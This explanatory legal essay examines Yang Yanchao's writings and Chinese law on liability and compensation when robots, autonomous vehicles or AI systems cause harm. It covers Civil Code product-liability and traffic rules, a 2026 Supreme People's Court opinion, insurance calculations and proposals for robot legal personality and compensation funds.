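# Yang Yanchao on liability for harms caused by robots, autonomous vehicles and AI

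## Yang Yanchao's writings and the Chinese liability rules they address

Yang Yanchao (杨延超) is a Chinese legal scholar who writes on robots, artificial intelligence (AI) and intellectual property. Yang works at the Institute of Law of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research body in Beijing. The author's note to *人工知能と知的財産権の変革*, Yang's article of about 2022 on how AI changes intellectual property, lists Yang as a research fellow at the institute, director of a research centre on science, technology and law, and professor at the CASS university. Yang Lixin (杨立新), a well-known authority on tort law who has also written about AI, is a different person.

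Tort law sets out when one person must compensate another for harm, whether or not they had a contract. Most of its rules were developed for things that a person controlled, or whose behaviour a manufacturer had fixed before sale. A robot or driverless car that learns from data and chooses its own actions does not fit either description well. The injured person may face a producer (the company that made the system), an operator (a firm that runs it as a service, such as a robotaxi company) and a user, each of whom can blame the others. Chinese courts have had to rely mainly on three statutes that legislators wrote with older machines in mind: the Civil Code, the Road Traffic Safety Law and the Product Quality Law.

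### Yang's texts

Yang wrote about copyright before turning to robots. Yang's 2007 book, 《作品精神权利论》, deals with the moral rights of authors, such as the right to put one's name to a work. In 2019 Law Press published Yang's 《机器人法:构建人类未来新秩序》 (*Robot Law: Building a New Order for Humanity's Future*). Yang cites it in a later article on AI in the courts when discussing how machine learning works and the problem of opaque algorithms.

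The Japanese comparative law journal 比較法学 published that article and another by Yang among the papers of a Japanese-Chinese symposium. The earlier of the two, *司法裁判における人工知能の応用に関する法理分析*, dates from about 2020 and is about how much of a judge's work AI can do in court and where its role should end. Yang draws partly on experiments in which a laboratory robot called FILE learned to draft lawyers' opinions in intellectual-property disputes, and machine learning worked better on repetitive matters such as traffic violations than on homicide, where motives and relationships differ from case to case. Yang would leave fact-finding and the emotional side of judging mostly to people, give machines much of the application of law to settled facts, and have a specialist body review the algorithms.

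One sentence in that article directly concerns injuries. Yang writes that because products and algorithms have fused, traditional product liability is largely turning into "algorithm liability", and the need for expert review of algorithms is growing. Yang does not define the term there or say who would owe what to whom. Yang is more explicit about the algorithmic "black hole". Producers keep their algorithms as trade secrets, and even if the algorithms were published, most people could not follow the mathematics or the code. Yang is discussing litigants who want to challenge a courtroom robot, but someone hit by a delivery robot would face the same problem if they had to prove what was wrong with its software.

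In the article on intellectual property, Yang considers who should own what an AI system creates. Yang rejects giving the rights to the system's inventor, who does not fully control the output, or to the owners of the training material, who may be too numerous to count. Yang is more receptive to treating the AI as a fictional legal subject, much as the law treats a company. For Yang, the main merit of this approach is that it settles how to share the benefits. Yang takes the idea from a draft European Parliament report on civil-law rules for robots, which suggested a status of "electronic person" partly so that a robot could make good the damage it caused. Yang's article discusses the benefits but not compensation for damage. Its predictions cover only what Yang calls the age of weak AI, before machines acquire human-like reasoning and judgements of value.

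In *Construction of China's AI Law Theoretical System*, the most recent of these writings, Yang (2024) turns to the broader legal theory that AI law would need in the period of foundation models (large models that developers adapt to many tasks). Yang wants that theory to secure human values, rights and safety and to steer the technology away from malicious uses.

Neither of the two symposium articles sets out a scheme for compensating people hurt by machines, though the 2019 book may say more on the subject. Readers therefore have to interpret "algorithm liability" by comparing it with product liability, which Yang expects it to replace.

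### Fault, and liability without it

The Civil Code's default rule is fault liability, which arises only if someone acted wrongly or carelessly. Under article 1165, a person who through fault infringes another's civil rights or interests and causes damage is liable for it. The injured person ordinarily has to prove the wrongful act, the defendant's fault, the damage, and that the act caused the damage. Where a statute presumes fault, the article's second paragraph makes the defendant liable unless they prove they were not at fault.

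Article 1166 deals with no-fault liability, which arises whether or not anyone was careless. It applies only where another provision imposes such liability, so a court that thought humanoid robots too dangerous for the ordinary fault-based rule could not rest a judgment on article 1166 alone. It would have to fit the robot into an existing category of no-fault liability, and for most robots the obvious one is the defective product.

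A robot cannot be at fault under these rules because Chinese law gives it no legal personality, meaning the capacity to hold rights, owe duties and be sued in one's own name. The fault has to belong to a person or a company, such as a user who ignored a warning or an operator that skipped maintenance.

### Defective products

Under article 1202, a producer is liable when a defect in its product causes damage to another. The injured person must prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them, but not negligence.

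Article 1203 lets the injured person claim from either the producer or the seller. Whichever of them pays can then recover the money from the other if the other was responsible for the defect, a right called recourse. Suppose a household robot breaks its owner's wrist, causing a loss of 80,000 yuan. The owner can sue the local shop instead of a manufacturer at the other end of the country. If the flaw lay in the design, the shop can recover the 80,000 yuan from the producer. If the shop caused the flaw, perhaps by fitting a sensor badly, a producer that has already paid can recover the money from the shop.

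Neither article names the designers of the AI inside a product when they are not its producer. Ning Jincheng and Li Ruisheng (2020), in *人工智能致损对传统《侵权责任法》的挑战及立法回应*, considered this a gap. They regarded AI as a product and wanted the legislature to make its designers liable without fault as well. They also wanted to shift the burden of proof on design defects to the defendant, because such defects are so hard to prove.

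The Code does not define a defect, so courts look to article 46 of the Product Quality Law. According to Huang Chenchen's *论人工智能缺陷产品生产者的刑事责任* (2020), the article generally treats a defect as an unreasonable danger to persons or to other people's property. Where a national or industry standard exists to protect health and safety, a product that falls short of it is defective. Read literally, the article replaces the general test with the standard wherever there is one, so a robot that met every standard and still crushed someone's hand would not be defective. On the other reading, the standard is a minimum, and a product can comply with it and still be unreasonably dangerous. The choice matters less where standards are missing, and Huang found in 2020 that China had not yet built a system of safety standards for AI products. Courts therefore had to rely on the "unreasonable danger" test, which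 is hard to apply to a system whose choices nobody can fully explain.

Even with a proven defect, article 41 of the Product Quality Law gives the producer three ways out:

- The producer never put the product into circulation.
- The defect did not exist when the product went into circulation.
- Science and technology at that time could not have revealed the defect.

The last defence, for development risks, depends on the general state of knowledge, so a producer that merely failed to look for a defect cannot use it. Machine learning complicates all three defences. If a robot picks up a dangerous habit from its surroundings a year after sale, the producer can argue that the defect arose later. The claimant can reply that the capacity to learn dangerous habits was itself a defect on the day of sale. Software updates add a further difficulty, because the statute is written for products released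 once, and a car may receive new driving software every few weeks.

Article 1206 of the Civil Code limits these defences. A producer or seller that discovers a defect after the product has gone into circulation must act promptly, by halting sales, issuing warnings or recalling the product. If it acts late or ineffectively and the harm grows, it is liable for the increase. It must also pay the necessary costs that a recall causes the injured person. A producer might thus owe nothing for a first accident that nobody could have foreseen, but be liable for later ones if it failed to respond properly. Article 1207 allows punitive damages for death or serious damage to health if the producer or seller knew of the defect and went on producing or selling the product, or failed to take the effective measures that article 1206 requires.

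### Traffic accidents

Road accidents have their own liability rules. Article 1208 of the Code refers courts to the road-safety statutes and to the Code's own provisions, and the main rule is article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Every motor vehicle in China must carry third-party traffic insurance, and the insurer that issued it pays first, up to its limit. Article 76 then divides the rest of the liability according to who collided with whom.

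When two motor vehicles collide, liability is divided according to fault. If one driver has 300,000 yuan of loss still uncovered and the other driver bears 70 per cent of the blame, the other driver owes 210,000 yuan. If a car strikes a pedestrian who did nothing wrong and has the same uncovered loss, the "motor-vehicle side" (机动车一方) owes the full 300,000 yuan. Proof that the pedestrian was also at fault reduces that sum. A motor-vehicle side that was not at fault owes at most 10 per cent, here 30,000 yuan, and owes nothing if the pedestrian ran into the car on purpose.

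The wording does not settle cases where neither party was at fault. One clause makes the vehicle side pay in full if the pedestrian was blameless, while another caps the vehicle side's share at a tenth if it was blameless itself. Such cases are uncommon with human drivers but could become common with automated ones. For example, a pedestrian might cross on green and the person in the car might do everything the manual required, but the software misreads the scene.

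Article 76 also does not specify who belongs to the motor-vehicle side. In practice that has meant drivers, owners and those who manage vehicles. Under article 1209 of the Code, when someone rents or borrows a car, the user is liable for the accident and the owner is liable only for their own fault. This works tolerably at Level 3, where the car drives itself but a human must take over on request, but badly at Level 4, where the car needs no human within set conditions and the "user" may be a passenger asleep in the back. Shen Jianbo (2024) explains in *中国における自動運転車による交通事故責任についての考察（1）* that China's own standard for these levels, GB/T 40429-2021, drew on the American SAE J3016.

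An injured pedestrian can also claim against the producer under article 1202, but must then prove a defect, which article 76 does not require. Some local legislatures have begun to combine the two sets of rules. According to *地方法规自动驾驶汽车交通事故责任规则比较研究*, a comparison of these local rules, traffic-accident rules cover the human's responsibility when the automated system was off, and product liability in principle covers the vehicle's responsibility when it was on. The comparison presents the local rules as experiments ahead of a uniform national law.

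### From the 2009 law to the Civil Code

Yang's 2019 book came out while China was still drafting the Code. The Communist Party's Central Committee had decided on codification in October 2014. Wang Chen (2022), in *中華人民共和国民法典*, describes a two-stage plan in which the general provisions came first and the remaining books second, before all were combined. The National People's Congress passed the general provisions in March 2017 and the complete Code on 28 May 2020. The Code took effect on 1 January 2021 and replaced the Tort Liability Law of 2009, but the Product Quality Law and the Road Traffic Safety Law stayed in force.

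The most recent references in Yang's article on the courts date from August 2019, so its "traditional product liability" meant the rules in the 2009 law, most of which were kept in later law.

| Subject | 2009 law | Civil Code | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault liability | Art. 6 | Art. 1165 | The text now mentions damage expressly |
| No-fault liability | Art. 7 | Art. 1166 | Wording only |
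| Producer's liability | Art. 41 | Art. 1202 | Nothing of substance |
| Seller's own liability | Art. 42 | None | Dropped from the Code; a similar rule remains in the Product Quality Law |
| Choice of defendant, recourse | Art. 43 | Art. 1203 | Nothing of substance |
| Duties after sale | Art. 46 | Art. 1206 | Adds halting sales and recall costs; ties liability to the increase in harm |
| Punitive damages | Art. 47 | Art. 1207 | Now also covers failure to take effective measures after sale |
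| Traffic accidents | Art. 48 | Art. 1208 | Refers to the Code as well as to road-safety law |

The changes to articles 1206 and 1207 matter most for autonomous systems. A company that monitors its fleet over the internet will often learn of a defect early, and the Code increases the company's liability if it fails to act.

During the drafting of the Civil Code, Wang Liming (2018), in *人工智能时代对民法学的新挑战*, urged the legislature to respond actively to AI while leaving the technology room to develop. Wang listed the attribution of tort liability among the areas that needed adjustment, along with personality rights, data and intellectual property. The legislature did respond on personality rights, with article 1019 forbidding the use of information technology to forge a person's likeness, but the Code's book on tort liability contains no article on robots, algorithms or automated driving.

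## Deciding who is liable when a robot, vehicle or AI system causes harm

A court cannot order a robot to pay, so it has to find a person or company that should. It will normally ask whether a human was in control, whether the machine had a defect, and whether the operator or user breached a duty. If the claimant can prove none of these, the court has to decide whether to award them anything. Yang's symposium articles are relevant to defects through their discussion of "algorithm liability", but they do not divide liability among producers, operators and users.

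Judges now have more guidance than when Yang wrote those articles. On 7 September 2026 the Supreme People's Court (2026) issued *关于依法审理涉人工智能纠纷案件的意见*, a 24-article opinion on AI disputes and the first such document from China's highest court. China has no dedicated AI law, so the opinion covers how to apply existing statutes. The court deliberately left out questions on which it found no consensus.

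### Who was in control

Yang does not discuss control of vehicles in these articles. The closest point is Yang's remark that an inventor does not fully control what an AI system creates. Yang does not extend this to injuries by arguing that a producer should not answer for behaviour it could not fully control. That argument would be weak, because product liability has never depended on the producer controlling everything a product does after sale. It is enough that the producer put a defective product into circulation.

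For cars, current law depends on whether the system assists a driver or replaces one. Below Level 3, the human is still the driver, even when the software is steering. The Supreme People's Court confirmed this in guiding case 271, a model decision for lower courts. An Ranran (2026) recounts in *读懂最高法新规* that in September 2025 a drunk man used a banned gadget to bypass his car's safety monitoring and went to sleep in the passenger seat. The car drove for 20 minutes and then stopped. The trial court convicted him of dangerous driving, sentenced him to a month and 15 days of detention and fined him 4,000 yuan. The case was criminal, but courts will apply the same reasoning to a driver who blames the software to avoid paying compensation.

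This rule caused a problem in some accidents where the assistance system switched itself off about a second before impact and handed control back to the driver. The driver was then technically in control but had no time to act. Liu Xi (2026) discusses this practice in *“临危甩锅”成历史！最高法首份涉人工智能司法裁判规则出台*. Under the September opinion, the injured person can sue both the driver and the producer or seller if a defect and the driver's mistake together caused the harm. A last-second handover therefore does not necessarily end the case against the producer, although the claimant still has to prove the defect.

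Automated driving is harder, because the road-safety statute is written for vehicles with a driver. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress held the first reading of a full revision of that statute on 25 August 2026. In *为自动驾驶划定安全红线*, Liu Yan (2026) reports that the draft defines an automated vehicle as one that continuously performs the whole driving task in the driver's place within its design conditions. An automated car with the system switched off counts as an ordinary car. Zheng Zhifeng, a law professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law, told Liu Yan that the existing provisions on conventional vehicles cannot apply directly to automated ones, because the system does the driving.

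The Supreme People's Court takes a different approach for now. In a commentary published with the opinion, which An Ranran summarises, Zhou Jiahai, head of the court's research office, and colleagues wrote that the ordinary rules on traffic accidents and product liability still apply until the legislature makes special ones. A judge should first divide liability between the parties to the accident, such as the car's side and a pedestrian. The judge should then use the cause of the accident to decide who on the car's side is ultimately liable, under product liability or ordinary fault rules.

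Zheng has a point that rules about a driver's mistakes do not fit a car without a driver. The court's method initially avoids much of this difficulty, because a pedestrian can claim against the "motor-vehicle side" without showing who or what was driving. But it does not settle who belongs to that side when the driver's seat is empty.

Shenzhen has its own rules on who is liable when an autonomous vehicle causes harm. According to Law.asia's *China's Autonomous Vehicle Regulations*, the driver of a Level 3 car must respond immediately to a takeover request from the system. If a car with a driver is at fault in an accident, the driver pays compensation. For driverless cars at Levels 4 and 5, the owner or the company managing the vehicle is responsible. These rules make it easy for the injured person to identify the defendant, but they are harsher on Level 3 drivers. Read literally, they make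 the driver pay if the car causes an accident by running a red light on its own, even if the driver was using the system as intended and received no takeover request.

### Was there a defect

Yang's answer at this step is "algorithm liability", which could mean two different things in court. The producer could remain the defendant, with the court mainly examining the software. Or the firm that wrote the algorithm could become an additional defendant if it did not make the product. Suppose a carmaker buys its driving software from a supplier, and the car hits a cyclist because the software misclassified the cyclist as a shadow. The cyclist can already sue the carmaker, because the software was part of the car. Only the second version would also let the cyclist sue the supplier directly, which would matter if the carmaker had gone bankrupt.

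The first version is closer to what Yang wrote, because Yang connects algorithm liability with a growing need for expert review, and experts would help the court find and understand the flaw. Yang's sentence does not suggest that claimants should no longer have to prove a flaw, or that producers should pay for harm caused by software that worked properly.

Ning and Li, whose proposal for designers' liability predates the Code, are more definite. They see the design of AI as complex and independent enough to justify treating the designer as a separate defendant. Their reversal of the burden of proof would probably help injured people more. It would add nothing for a claimant who can already prove a design defect, but one who knows only that the machine behaved strangely would win unless the defendant could show that the design was sound. However, some producers would pay for accidents that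 no reasonable design could have prevented, because nobody can reconstruct what happened.

Ning and Li would also add ethical norms to the test for a defect, to guard against AI that harms people "intentionally". This test would be hard to apply. If a car swerves into one pedestrian to avoid three others, the car may not have malfunctioned, and a judge would have to decide which ethical norm the producer should have followed.

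The Supreme People's Court has been more cautious about proof. When the cause of an accident is unclear, a court can require the producer, seller or operator to supply complete and genuine records of what the automated or assisted driving system did, as far as the case needs them. Before the opinion came out, Ji Xuehong, who directs a car-industry research centre at North China University of Technology, had told Liu Xi that carmakers should bear more of the burden of proof because they hold the data. The rule on records does not go that far, because a claimant suing the producer still loses if the records are inconclusive.

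Event records also solve only part of the problem that Yang calls the algorithmic "black hole". They may show that a car detected an object, classified it as a plastic bag and did not brake, without showing why it classified the object that way or whether a better system would have done otherwise. A court would still need someone who can examine the software, so Yang's emphasis on expert review is useful under any liability rule.

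New safety standards should make some defects easier to prove. A mandatory national standard for combined driver-assistance systems, GB 47955—2026, takes effect on 1 January 2027. Failing to meet it will be enough to make a car defective under the Product Quality Law.

### Did the operator or user breach a duty

Yang's articles set no duties of maintenance, supervision or takeover for operators and users. The September opinion confirms that fault liability remains the default in AI cases. The Supreme People's Court wants judges assessing fault to consider how people were using the system, how autonomous and transparent it was, and how much harm it could do. They should also consider what the developer or provider did to prevent harm, what was technically possible, and how far the user could foresee and control the damage.

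These factors shift responsibility as machines become more autonomous. A warehouse worker who steers a robot by remote control can usually foresee what it will do, but one who only tells it to clear an aisle has much less control over its route. If the robot's behaviour is also opaque, the worker's employer may have had no way to anticipate the accident, and more of the blame should fall on whoever designed or supplied the system. Under the opinion, courts should also distinguish between general-purpose and specialised models, and between open-source and closed ones, because developers differ in how much control they keep. For example, a company that runs a model on its own servers can correct it overnight, while a developer that released its model for anyone to download cannot recall every copy.

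Fault liability has the advantage of holding people liable only for carelessness, which leaves developers room to try new things. Its drawback is that the injured person has to discover what a company failed to do, often from documents that only the company has. The opinion lists factors for a judge to consider, but the claimant still has to do that work. Ning and Li's approach makes it unnecessary to ask whether a designer was careless, though it would not help someone injured because of bad maintenance.

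The opinion makes a generative AI provider's liability depend on notice. If a chatbot invents a criminal record for someone, that person can notify the provider with preliminary evidence and proof of identity. A provider that then fails to stop the output in time is liable for the resulting damage. A user who deliberately prompts the system to produce the defamatory text is also liable. Requiring notice works reasonably well for a false statement that a system might repeat, but it doesn't help someone a robot has already injured.

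Judges have also begun to pay attention to robots in factories and warehouses. Li (2026), in *Chinese judge addresses legal questions as embodied AI industry booms*, reports that Wang Jiangqiao of the Hangzhou Intermediate People's Court has outlined rules of "layered liability" for harm caused by AI-powered robots. The name suggests that several parties will be liable according to their roles, which would be consistent with the opinion the Supreme People's Court issued three months later.

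When a driver's carelessness and a defect in an assisted-driving car together cause harm, the opinion points courts to article 1172 of the Civil Code. Each wrongdoer is liable for a share that matches their responsibility, or for an equal share if the court cannot determine their contributions. The commentary by Zhou and colleagues presents this as helping injured people, especially when the driver has little money and the insurance does not cover the loss. It does help compared with suing the driver alone, but less than a rule that lets the claimant recover everything from either defendant. If the court assigns 60 per cent of the liability to a driver who has no money, article 1172 does not make the producer cover that share.

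The opinion contains no matching rule for automated driving. Zhang Li, dean of the law school at China University of Political Science and Law, told An Ranran that this is mainly because there is no driver to share the blame. Zhang did not rule out liability for people in the car, perhaps for failing to supervise it, but expected the question to be settled in practice. Almost no automated cars were yet on Chinese roads, apart from those in road tests and demonstration projects.

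Producers can also breach duties through their advertising. Under the opinion, buyers can claim against a carmaker that misled them about a car's level of automation. This right belongs to consumers, so a pedestrian hit by an overconfident driver would still have to rely on traffic or product liability. The advertising could help explain, though, why the driver was not watching the road.

### Making the robot itself liable

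Yang's idea of AI as a fictional legal subject concerns the benefits of AI's creations. It is not evidence that Yang proposes making robots pay for the injuries they cause.

Shi Guanbin (2019) did consider legal personality as a way of handling accidents, in *人工智能民事主体资格论*. Shi saw no decisive legal or ethical obstacle to granting it and suggested giving each AI system compulsory insurance money from which it could pay, comparable to a company's registered capital. The scheme could deal with both automated driving and the ownership of AI creations. But Shi thought legal personality was not urgent while existing law could still cope, and would decide the question by whether it served human interests better.

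Legal personality would help injured people by giving them an obvious defendant. A pedestrian could sue the car without having to work out whether the software supplier, the fleet company or the mechanic had caused the accident. But the legislature would still have to decide whether a robot is liable for every injury or only for those caused by its mistakes, and in the latter case, what standard of care it must meet. It could just as well impose no-fault liability on the operator, who already has a legal identity and can probably pay damages.

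The robot's fund could also limit compensation. If a robot with a fund of 500,000 yuan causes an injury costing 800,000, a claimant who can sue only the robot is left 300,000 yuan short, while the company that profited from the robot keeps its other assets. Keeping the producer and operator liable for the rest would solve this problem, but legal personality would then add little beyond a first source of payment.

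Yang and Fanaei (2023), in *Legal Status of Intelligent Robots in Chinese Law*, reject legal personality for robots and recommend product liability. This Yang is not Yang Yanchao. They concluded that intelligent robots do not qualify as natural or legal persons under Chinese civil law. Ning and Li likewise found that AI does not meet the civil-law requirements for personality. These objections rest on current law, which a legislature could change. A practical objection seems stronger, since existing companies can already hold the money, buy the insurance and answer the claim.

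### Traffic offences and crimes

Yang takes no position on criminal or administrative liability in the symposium articles. The draft Road Traffic Safety Law would make the producer or importer answer to the authorities for traffic violations that occur while a car's automated driving system is active. A company that believes the violation was unrelated to the system would have to prove it, as Wu Wei (2026) reports in *道路交通安全法拟修订，自动驾驶汽车道路交通安全制度将写入法律*. The company would also have to ensure that nobody can activate the system outside its design conditions.

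These provisions concern penalties for violations and do not make the producer compensate an injured pedestrian. They might still help the pedestrian, because police could obtain the car's data when investigating a crash, and a finding that the system had run a red light would be useful evidence of a defect. The draft went out for 30 days of public comment on 28 August 2026, according to *道交法修订草案征求意见已公布* by Ren Guoyong (2026). It needs further readings and the votes of more than half of the Standing Committee's members, according to *道交法修订草案新增专章规定* by An Limin (2026). Until a revision takes effect, article 76 of the existing statute governs compensation.

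Criminal lawyers disagree about how well existing offences cover producers. Pi Yong argues in *论自动驾驶汽车生产者的刑事责任* that prosecutors would struggle to convict either the producer or the user when an automated car crashes on its own. Pi would therefore create a new system making producers responsible for safety throughout a car's use and punishing serious refusals to meet that duty. Wei Chao (2024), in *自动驾驶汽车交通肇事的刑法归责*, is more willing to convict producers for accidents caused by design defects. Wei argues that a producer that carelessly creates an unacceptable risk can be convicted without having foreseen the exact chain of events, so an opaque algorithm is no excuse. Both are reluctant to punish users. Wei argues that users may trust the car to obey traffic law, and Pi warns against setting their duty of care too high.

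### One robotaxi accident, four causes

In this invented example, a Level 4 robotaxi hits a pedestrian who is crossing on a green light, causing losses of 1.1 million yuan. One company made the car and its software, another owns and operates the fleet, and the only person inside is a passenger. The last variation replaces the robotaxi with a private Level 3 car.

| Cause | Liable under current national law | Yang's answer |
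|---|---|---|
| Proven software defect | The producer or seller for the defect; the pedestrian can also claim against the operator as the motor-vehicle side | Probably the producer, if "algorithm liability" keeps the present defendant |
| Poor maintenance by the operator | The operator | None stated |
| No provable defect or fault | The operator as the motor-vehicle side, though perhaps for only a small share | None stated |
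| Level 3 user ignored a request to take over | The user; also the producer if a defect contributed | None stated |

If the defect is proven, the pedestrian can choose whom to sue and will probably start with the operator, because a claim under the traffic rules does not require proof of what was wrong with the software. Under Shenzhen's rules, the claim would be against the same company, as owner or manager. Algorithm liability would not help this pedestrian much, because the difficult step, proving the defect, is already done.

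Now suppose the software was sound but the operator ignored weeks of warnings about a dirty sensor. The operator is at fault and therefore liable. It might argue that a well-designed car would have refused to drive in that condition. If the court agrees, the design was also defective, and the producer shares the liability. The passenger had no control over either problem and owes nothing.

When nobody can prove a defect or fault, the product-liability claim fails. The pedestrian can still claim against the operator under article 76, but the amount depends on how the court reads that article's conflicting clauses on parties who are not at fault. Under Ning and Li's reversed burden of proof, the producer would be liable for a suspected design defect unless it could show there was none. A person hurt by a household robot in similar circumstances would be worse off, because article 76 would not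 apply and the default rule requires fault.

Liability in the Level 3 case depends on what happened after the takeover request. If the car gave clear warning and the user kept watching a film, the user breached the duty to take over and is liable, as Shenzhen's rule also provides. If the first warning came half a second before impact, the user had no real chance to respond, and the short warning may be a defect. A court could also find both that the warning came too late and that the user responded too slowly. The September opinion expressly provides for shared liability only in assisted driving, but article 1172 of the Code has no such limit, so the court could still divide the loss between user and producer.

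## Paying the injured person through insurance or a compensation fund

Even if a court finds the robotaxi's operator liable, the pedestrian still has to collect the 1.1 million yuan. For road accidents, Chinese law requires some insurance and sets the order in which insurers and the liable party pay. That system doesn't cover injuries caused by a robot in a warehouse or a kitchen.

Yang's symposium articles propose neither compulsory insurance nor a compensation fund (a pool of money that pays injured people when no liable party or insurer does). They therefore leave open who would contribute, what harm the money would cover, whether the injured person must prove fault or a defect, and whether the payer could recover the money from someone else. Some of Yang's other ideas could still change what the pedestrian receives.

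### Who pays after a road accident

Article 1213 of the Civil Code sets the order of payment when the motor-vehicle side is liable. The compulsory traffic insurer pays first, up to its limits. If the vehicle also has commercial cover, the commercial insurer pays next, as its contract provides. The liable party owes whatever remains.

In September 2020, regulators set the compulsory insurance limits at 180,000 yuan for death or disability, 18,000 for medical costs and 2,000 for property. If the insured side bears no responsibility for the accident, the limits fall to 18,000, 1,800 and 100 yuan. Money left under one limit cannot cover losses under another.

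Suppose 1,000,000 yuan of the pedestrian's loss is for disability and 100,000 for treatment, and the operator has a commercial policy that pays up to 500,000. The table compares an operator that is fully liable with one that is not at fault and owes the maximum of 10 per cent under article 76 of the Road Traffic Safety Law.

| Amount in yuan | Fully liable | Not at fault, 10 per cent ceiling |
|---|---|---|
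| Compulsory insurer, for disability | 180,000 | 18,000 |
| Compulsory insurer, for treatment | 18,000 | 1,800 |
| Loss remaining after compulsory insurance | 902,000 | 1,080,200 |
| Commercial insurer | 500,000 | 108,020 |
| Operator | 402,000 | 0 |
| Total the pedestrian receives | 1,100,000 | 127,820 |
| Loss the pedestrian bears | 0 | 972,180 |

The figures in the right-hand column hold if the commercial policy covers liability without fault and the court applies the ceiling even though the pedestrian did nothing wrong. If the court instead follows the clause that protects blameless pedestrians, the pedestrian is owed the full 1.1 million yuan. The operator's own share would then be 402,000 yuan with the higher compulsory limits, or 580,200 yuan if the insurer could rely on the lower ones.

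More insurance would solve only one of these problems. National rules from 2021 require companies testing automated cars on public roads to have at least 5 million yuan of accident liability cover, or an equivalent guarantee, for each car. That would pay the 902,000 yuan in the first column even if the operator went bankrupt, but not the 972,180 yuan in the second, because a liability insurer pays only what its customer owes.

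The road accident relief fund (道路交通事故社会救助基金) would not fill that gap either. Part of its money comes from compulsory insurance premiums and fines on owners who fail to insure. Under article 1216 of the Code, it advances emergency treatment and funeral costs when the vehicle is unidentified or uninsured, or when emergency treatment costs more than the compulsory insurance limit. It normally covers the first seven days of emergency care. In the fully liable case, it would pay nothing towards the 1,000,000 yuan for disability. It could advance up to 82,000 yuan of the hospital bill if all the treatment fell within those rules, and then reclaim the money from whoever was responsible.

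If the software was defective, the operator and its commercial insurer may try to recover their payments from the producer. Article 60 of the Insurance Law lets an insurer that has paid take over its customer's claim against whoever caused the loss. The September opinion keeps self-driving cars under product liability, as Sun Haoliang (2026) explains in *规则转译*, so the insurer would probably have to prove the defect. If it did, the producer could have to bear the 902,000 yuan that the operator and its commercial insurer had paid. The compulsory insurer's position is less clear, because the regulation governing compulsory insurance provides for recourse in cases such as drunk or unlicensed driving but does not mention defective driving software.

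### How Yang's ideas would affect these sums

Algorithm review is the most promising of Yang's ideas for this pedestrian. Yang's article on the courts sets out how it would work for robots that help judges. Their makers would have to publish the mathematical formulas, the code and the thinking behind the design from the first day of use. Litigants and members of the public could then ask a specialist body to examine the algorithm. That body could decide whether the algorithm was unlawful and whether it had affected the outcome of a particular case.

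Yang does not extend the procedure to road accidents. If the legislature did, a review body could look for a flaw in the robotaxi's software and decide whether it caused the collision. If it found both a flaw and causation, an accident with no provable defect would become an ordinary product-liability claim, and the producer would owe the 972,180 yuan that the pedestrian otherwise risks losing. Where the operator is already fully liable, the pedestrian would receive the same total, but the operator and its insurer could more easily recover their money from the producer.

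Carmakers would object to publishing their code. Yang's case for full publication is also stronger for software used in courts, because people need to be able to challenge a machine that helps judge them. After a car accident, an investigator could examine the software in confidence. If the review found no flaw, the pedestrian would still not be compensated, which is the main limit of algorithm liability without a compensation fund.

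Yang discusses how to calculate compensation only for infringements of intellectual property. In Yang's article on that subject, an algorithm would estimate the damages from production and sales data, the extent of the infringement and the most similar past judgments. The judge could change the figure but would have to give reasons, and fuller ones for a major change. Yang thinks this would make awards more consistent.

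The method would probably matter less for injuries. Chinese courts already calculate disability compensation largely with a formula based on average income, the degree of disability and a fixed number of years. An algorithm might help more with compensation for mental suffering, where judges have wider discretion. The algorithm would only set the amount, and the pedestrian would still need someone to pay it.

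The same article considers treating AI as a fictional legal subject that holds the rights to its own creations, with an agent exercising the property rights on its behalf. An AI that earned licence fees would then have assets that could be used to pay injured people. Yang does not suggest this use, and the assets would be an unreliable source of compensation, since a delivery robot, for example, may never create anything that earns money.

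### A separate pot of money for each robot

By contrast, the compulsory insurance money that Shi proposes for each AI system is meant for accidents. Shi compares it to a company's registered capital, but the comparison can't be used to work out how much each system would need, because China abolished the general minimum for registered capital in 2014.

John Frank Weaver, an American lawyer, would use insurance or a reserve fund more narrowly. In *人工智能机器人的法律责任*, a 2019 Chinese translation from a book on AI and the law, Weaver distinguishes AI that mainly makes life convenient from AI that mainly improves people's performance at work, and says people have a duty to supervise only the second kind. The robotaxi's passenger would therefore have no duty to watch the road, while a surgeon working with an AI system would presumably have to supervise it. The AI's own insurance or reserve fund would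 pay if no supervisor was careless, nobody else who interacted with the AI caused the harm, and the product had no defect.

In this situation, existing law may leave the pedestrian with 127,820 yuan. Weaver's scheme could pay the rest if the insurance or reserve was large enough. Weaver also expects it to better reflect the true cause of accidents, encourage manufacturers to innovate and compensate people promptly. Some disputes about proof would remain, because an insurer that had to pay only when the product was sound would have a reason to blame a defect. The pedestrian could then be caught between the insurer and the producer.

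Feng Jue, who contributed to the symposium volume that includes Yang's article on the courts, argues against giving each automated car its own assets. Feng's *自動走行車による事故の責任分担時の財産基礎*, from about 2020, was partly a response to Xu Zhongyuan's proposal that producers, developers and drivers set up a dedicated pool of capital for a smart car. Feng argues that companies are useful because they gather scattered capital and put it to use. A separate fund for each car would scatter that capital again and leave it idle until an accident happened.

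Feng's stronger argument is about risk, since most cars will never cause a serious injury but nobody knows in advance which ones will. If 1,000 cars each have a reserve of 50,000 yuan, the total is 50 million, but a pedestrian with a loss of 1.1 million can collect only 50,000 from the car involved. With the same money in one pool, an insurer could pay 45 such losses in full. The objection is convincing against separate reserves, but much weaker against Weaver's insurance option, or against Shi's proposal if the insurance money comes from a policy that pools many robots.

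### A common fund

The European Parliament's resolution of February 2017 grew out of the draft report that Yang cites. In it, the Parliament asked the European Commission to consider whether to create a general compensation fund for all smart autonomous robots or a separate one for each category. It also asked whether contributions should be paid once, when a robot goes on sale, or regularly during its life.

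Some American scholars had suggested replacing product liability for automated cars with a fund like the one for vaccine injuries in the United States. The government created the vaccine fund because lawsuits had led companies to cut production, and financed it with a tax of 75 cents for each disease a vaccine prevents. Feng considers the comparison poor. Reactions to established vaccines are rare and fairly evenly spread over time and place, so the fund can predict its yearly payments. But a software failure or cyberattack could disable many cars in one area at once. Feng therefore expects a fund for automated cars to hold either far too much money or far too little.

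American nuclear law handles less predictable losses in layers. Under a rule that took effect in 2017, operators had to buy $450 million of commercial insurance for each reactor. If that runs out, a pool financed by the operators pays, and Congress decides what to do about any further loss. Feng doubts that this would suit cars either, because a reactor runs in a largely closed system while a car is exposed to whatever happens on the street. Both American schemes also depend on strict safety regulation to keep accidents rare.

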